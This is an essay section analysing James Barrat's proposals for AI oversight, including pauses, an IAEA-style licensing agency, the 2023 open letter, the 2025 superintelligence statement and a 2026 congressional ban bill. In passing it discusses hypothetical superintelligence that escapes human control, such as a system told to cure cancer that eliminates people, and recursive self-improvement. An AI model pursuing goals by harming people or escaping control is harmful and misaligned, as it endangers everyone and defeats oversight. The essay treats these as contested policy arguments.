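Barrat distrusts governments for different reasons. In 2013 he warned that "not everyone can be trusted" with AI, citing the NSA. The agency had collected more of Americans' phone records and emails than it could have used without AI tools to search them. In HuffPost he added that the NSA had avoided needing a judge's approval by breaking into overseas cables owned by Yahoo and Google.

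He also worried about weapons that choose their own targets. He told Smithsonian magazine that 56 countries were developing battlefield robots. Supporters argued that robots would be less emotional than soldiers and better at targeting, but he pointed to the civilians drones had killed. In HuffPost he wrote that international law didn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and that nobody had settled how such a weapon would distinguish civilians from combatants or who would be responsible for its mistakes. He expected poor countries to suffer most, because at first only rich ones could afford these weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the Bhopal article that people can create AI with tools no more expensive than a laptop, though the aircraft needed to use that AI as a weapon may still be expensive.

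His later examples cover surveillance as well as weapons. In his summary of the 2025 book, he wrote that AI systems track tens of millions of people in Xinjiang, in western China, and that surveillance systems in Gaza were turning into weapons systems. He told WXXI in 2026 that militaries were using AI to choose targets in Gaza and Iran with "no checks and balances".

This makes his proposals awkward, because he needs governments to oversee the companies but also fears how governments would use AI. A government that licensed AI developers would learn what the best systems could do, and might want them for its own army or police. Barrat warned in 2025 that whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain unprecedented power over the rest of the world. Yet in 2026 he called for a "Los Alamos project" to make AI safe, although in 2017 he had regretted the secrecy in which the Los Alamos laboratory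 built the first atomic bombs.

One part of a government can restrain another, at least partly. Barrat complained that the NSA had bypassed a judge, which implies that judges can protect people when agencies obey them. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in June 2015, two years after a leak exposed it. But the new law didn't stop the agency from tapping cables overseas, and people in Xinjiang have no independent court or legislature to turn to.

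Private testing is another possibility. Barrat mentioned Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that tests electrical goods and whose approval many retailers require. Unlike a government, such a body wouldn't be tempted to use AI for its own army or spies. But it would have no power over a developer whose customers don't care about its approval, and it couldn't inspect a military laboratory.

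That leaves the informed customers and voters Barrat was counting on in 2017. Customers are probably the weaker of the two, because a person who buys an AI product gets all of its benefit and bears only a tiny part of the risk. Amodei does report some such pressure, mostly from job candidates. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

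Voters can impose rules on everyone, but by 2026 Barrat had lost some confidence in them. When the WXXI host suggested that AI's unpopularity might soon transform politics, he replied, "I thought that would happen by now." A listener objected that China and Russia would continue developing AI whatever Americans did, and that intelligence services would continue even if every country signed a treaty. Barrat answered that China also wants to survive, and that fear would eventually bring the two governments together. Fear may change their official policies, but his answer doesn't explain how anyone would find a secret programme, and his own account of the NSA is a good reason to expect one.

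## Oversight and the question of a pause, 2023–2026

Barrat's 2025 summary of *The Intelligence Explosion* had one sentence on what anyone should do. He wrote that people need to "move forward" with strong oversight, regulation and transparency. He didn't say who should oversee the companies, which AI systems the rules should cover, what companies would have to disclose or what should happen to one that refused. The words "move forward" suggest that he wanted AI development to continue under rules, but by May 2026 he wanted it to stop.

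The missing details matter because the dangers in his summary call for quite different rules. Chatbots invent facts, such as a nonexistent Stanford study showing that chocolate improves memory. The law could treat this as a product defect and make companies pay for the damage. His summary also covers a superintelligence that is told to eliminate cancer and does so by eliminating people. Compensation would be useless in that case, so the rules would have to apply before a company trained the system.

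Barrat also mentions the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which high-frequency trading programs triggered. Within weeks, American regulators required exchanges to stop trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five. The rule made clear which shares it covered, what triggered a halt and how long the halt lasted. A pause in AI development would need the same precision, and it would have to work without a central exchange that can stop everyone at once.

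### The open letter of 2023

The best-known call for such a pause came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write common safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate could continue.

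The letter also listed policy measures, which Barrat's summary does not. They included a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, certification of AI systems, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered it, and the total later passed 31,000. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented, and none of them agreed to a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he made no commitment, and nobody outside the company could check. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and reported in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk launched his own AI company in July. No government imposed a moratorium. Albergotti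 (2023) noted in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that, six months after the letter, companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the institute, said he felt that many company leaders privately wanted a pause but couldn't stop alone. If so, the letter failed because of competition, one of the reasons Barrat gives. The signatories had foreseen this, so they asked governments to step in, but none was willing to.

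### The statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute launched a second appeal on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The appeal sets no time limit and does not cover existing products.

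The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That makes it something like drug approval, except that a drug regulator judges defined trials, while the statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how broad it must be. Developers also can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it. A law based on the statement would therefore have to set its limit somewhere below superintelligence, and most of the debate would be about where to set it.

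The institute also published an American poll, which Hardin (2026) summarises in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently counting everyone outside the 5 percent. But someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race. The 64 percent, still a clear majority, is a better measure.

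Barrat doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the letter or the statement, and it is unclear whether he signed either. He told WXXI in 2026 that the institute does important work, but he didn't mention its appeals. His speakers' bureau, Wolfman Productions, asks in *Can we Survive Superintelligence?* whether people should stop AI development or whether it is already too late, but this is publicity for his talks and gives no answer.

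### "Stop everything"

In May 2026, the WXXI host asked Barrat for a first step, however unlikely, and suggested unplugging AI right now. Barrat agreed and said he had "no reservation" about it. He said that if he were king, he would stop giving AI to children for free, keep it away from sensitive infrastructure and take it off the internet. He also called an AI version of the IAEA an absolute necessity and added that "we should stop everything until we've got that". The programme's captions have him saying at one point that it "doesn't make sense to stop", but this is almost certainly a transcription error, because he argues for stopping both before and after it.

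He also said that he used to try to be measured about AI, but gave up because nobody with the power to change course was doing anything.

Taking AI off the internet goes much further than either of the institute's appeals. It would shut down products that hundreds of millions of people use, including some of the medical and scientific tools that Barrat praises. But he was answering a question about an ideal world, so this is probably better read as a wish than a policy proposal.

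Barrat's other version, a halt until an inspectorate exists, is easier to turn into policy because it has a defined end. The IAEA was founded about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and the halt would last as long if an AI agency took the same time. But Barrat also wants researchers to work out how to use AI safely, and he said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried for twenty years and hadn't "gotten anywhere". If the halt had to continue until researchers succeeded, it could last for decades. The failure of one small non-profit is weak evidence of what a large government programme could do, but it gives little reason to promise a short pause.

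Barrat described the IAEA inaccurately. He said that nobody can start up a plutonium refinery or build a power plant without its approval, and that its inspectors can look down a country's missile silos. In fact, national regulators license power plants, and the agency doesn't inspect missiles. So he was asking for a body stronger than the IAEA, one that would license AI projects before they began. It would also be much stronger than the partnership with corporations he proposed around the time his first book came out. The licensing proposal fills one of the gaps in his 2025 summary, although he still didn't say which systems would need a licence.

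Others have proposed slowing down for a fixed period. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, force companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, argues that a delay gives society more time to solve the problems superintelligence would cause. Spreading power would make it harder for one company or country to dominate, but it would also give inspectors more developers to watch.

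### Asking for rules while expecting to fail

Publishers Weekly's review of Barrat's 2025 book quotes him as finding "some hope in these pages but not much" and doubting that "we're going to make it". By the time of the WXXI interview, he thought it was "practically too late", but he told listeners to "bet on regulation" instead of waiting for God to save them.

Barrat can be pessimistic and still call for a halt, just as a patient with a poor prognosis can still want the treatment that offers the best chance. Such a patient has little reason to settle for a mild treatment, so Barrat's 2026 demand for a halt fits his pessimism better than his 2025 request for oversight and transparency did. He must mean "practically" to allow for some chance, because if he saw none, a halt would have drawbacks and no benefit.

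The case for a halt doesn't depend on sharing Barrat's odds. The WXXI host said Sam Altman put the risk of human extinction at 2 percent and Dario Amodei put it at about 25 percent. If a halt cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would save 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive, on average. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. The halt would then be worthwhile if it lasted less than about thirteen years. These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out future generations. They also assume that a halt would reduce the risk, which many opponents of a pause deny.

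Steve Omohundro, who supplied much of Barrat's theory, is more hopeful than Barrat, and wrote in an endorsement of his 2025 book that he believes the problems it describes have solutions. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, still thinks persuasion can work. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. By May, Barrat had so little faith in persuasion that he thought a frightening accident might be needed, "because nothing else is working".

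### The danger of fixing the wrong rules

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, debated a ban on superintelligence with Tegmark on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira. Ball objects to early regulation in general because he thinks legislators don't yet know what to regulate. He warns that they may write rules for AI models when rules for companies would work better, give power to bodies that the industry has captured, or obstruct better solutions, such as open-source alternatives to the big companies' products.

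The 2023 letter proposed only a temporary limit, but if governments had made "more powerful than GPT-4" a permanent one, by 2026 it would have covered almost every commercial model, including cheap ones that nobody considers especially dangerous. A licensing body could raise the limit as evidence came in, which is an argument for Barrat's agency over a fixed ban. He could also reply that legislators who wait until they know exactly what to regulate will act too late.

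Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, the next year after new "reasoning" models impressed him. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This is close to the transparency Barrat asked for in 2025, so the two disagree much more about stopping AI than about disclosure.

Open-source AI is harder to settle. The Kirkus review of Barrat's 2025 book mentions a comparison between releasing open-source code and publishing plans for a nuclear bomb, but doesn't say who made it, so it may not be Barrat's. The comparison is too mild in one respect, because a published model needs no scarce material. But it is also too harsh, because published models, unlike bombs, have many harmless uses, and independent researchers can study their faults without a company's permission.

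### Losing ground to China

Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. An American halt might calm the public but hurt the other two goals. Barrat played down the problem on WXXI, saying he didn't think China's AI was "that great" and that for a long time Chinese developers had merely put shells over American models. His answer is weak because by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind, so the United States would probably lose its lead if it stopped alone for a year.

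Barrat's main argument offers a better reply. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds one first. The disagreement between people who want to beat China to superintelligence and people who want to stop is largely about whether anyone could control it. But this reply doesn't apply to weaker AI, which armies and companies can control and would miss, and which Barrat's demand to "stop everything" seems to include.

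*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would avoid this difficulty by halting only dangerous advances and keeping today's safe applications available. The treaty would begin with the United States and China. It would limit how much computing a developer may use to train a model, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips.

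A treaty also has to deal with countries that refuse to join. The Kirkus reviewer writes that an expert in Barrat's book envisions people having to destroy rogue data centres to protect humanity, but again doesn't name the expert. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2023. He declined to sign the open letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be much more believable against a weak state than against China. On WXXI, Barrat praised Yudkowsky's work but didn't call for airstrikes.

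### The missing other side

The Publishers Weekly reviewer also complained that Barrat gives few alternative perspectives, and concluded that the book "frightens more than it convinces". The Kirkus reviewer was kinder, and pointed out that Barrat acknowledges AI's benefits in medicine, robotics and research. But acknowledging those benefits doesn't answer the first reviewer's complaint, because it doesn't explain why people who doubt the danger are wrong.

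In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute five months before Barrat's book, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. They compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, not to a separate species. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when it works well. Their argument is a serious challenge to the case for a halt, though slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't necessarily slow an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones.

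Barrat told WXXI that so few people shared his alarm because they weren't smart enough about this narrow subject and weren't reading the right books. That can't explain the views of Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who know the subject well. People can also support regulation without fully agreeing with Barrat. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had found a possible hole in the first book's argument, endorsed the second. He thought AGI might be years or even decades away, but agreed that nobody was prepared for it and that "the time to act is now."

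### The bill in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It had not become law by early December. Barrat gave his interview four months before the bill was introduced, and he doesn't seem to have commented on the bill since.

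Like Barrat's demand, the bill combines a halt with a new regulator. But the department would be American, while Barrat wants an international body like the IAEA. The complaint in Reason's headline, that the bill would make existing AI illegal, is close to Ball's worry about badly chosen targets. That complaint would apply at least as strongly to unplugging everything.

In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Barrat's fear of an intelligence explosion depends on that step, so the ban would address it without restricting chatbots or medical tools. But AI already does much of the programming at AI companies, so legislators would have to decide how much of the work on a new model people must still do. The WXXI host recalled that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AI to write 99 percent of the company's code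 by the end of 2026, and Barrat replied that people were going to stop programming altogether.
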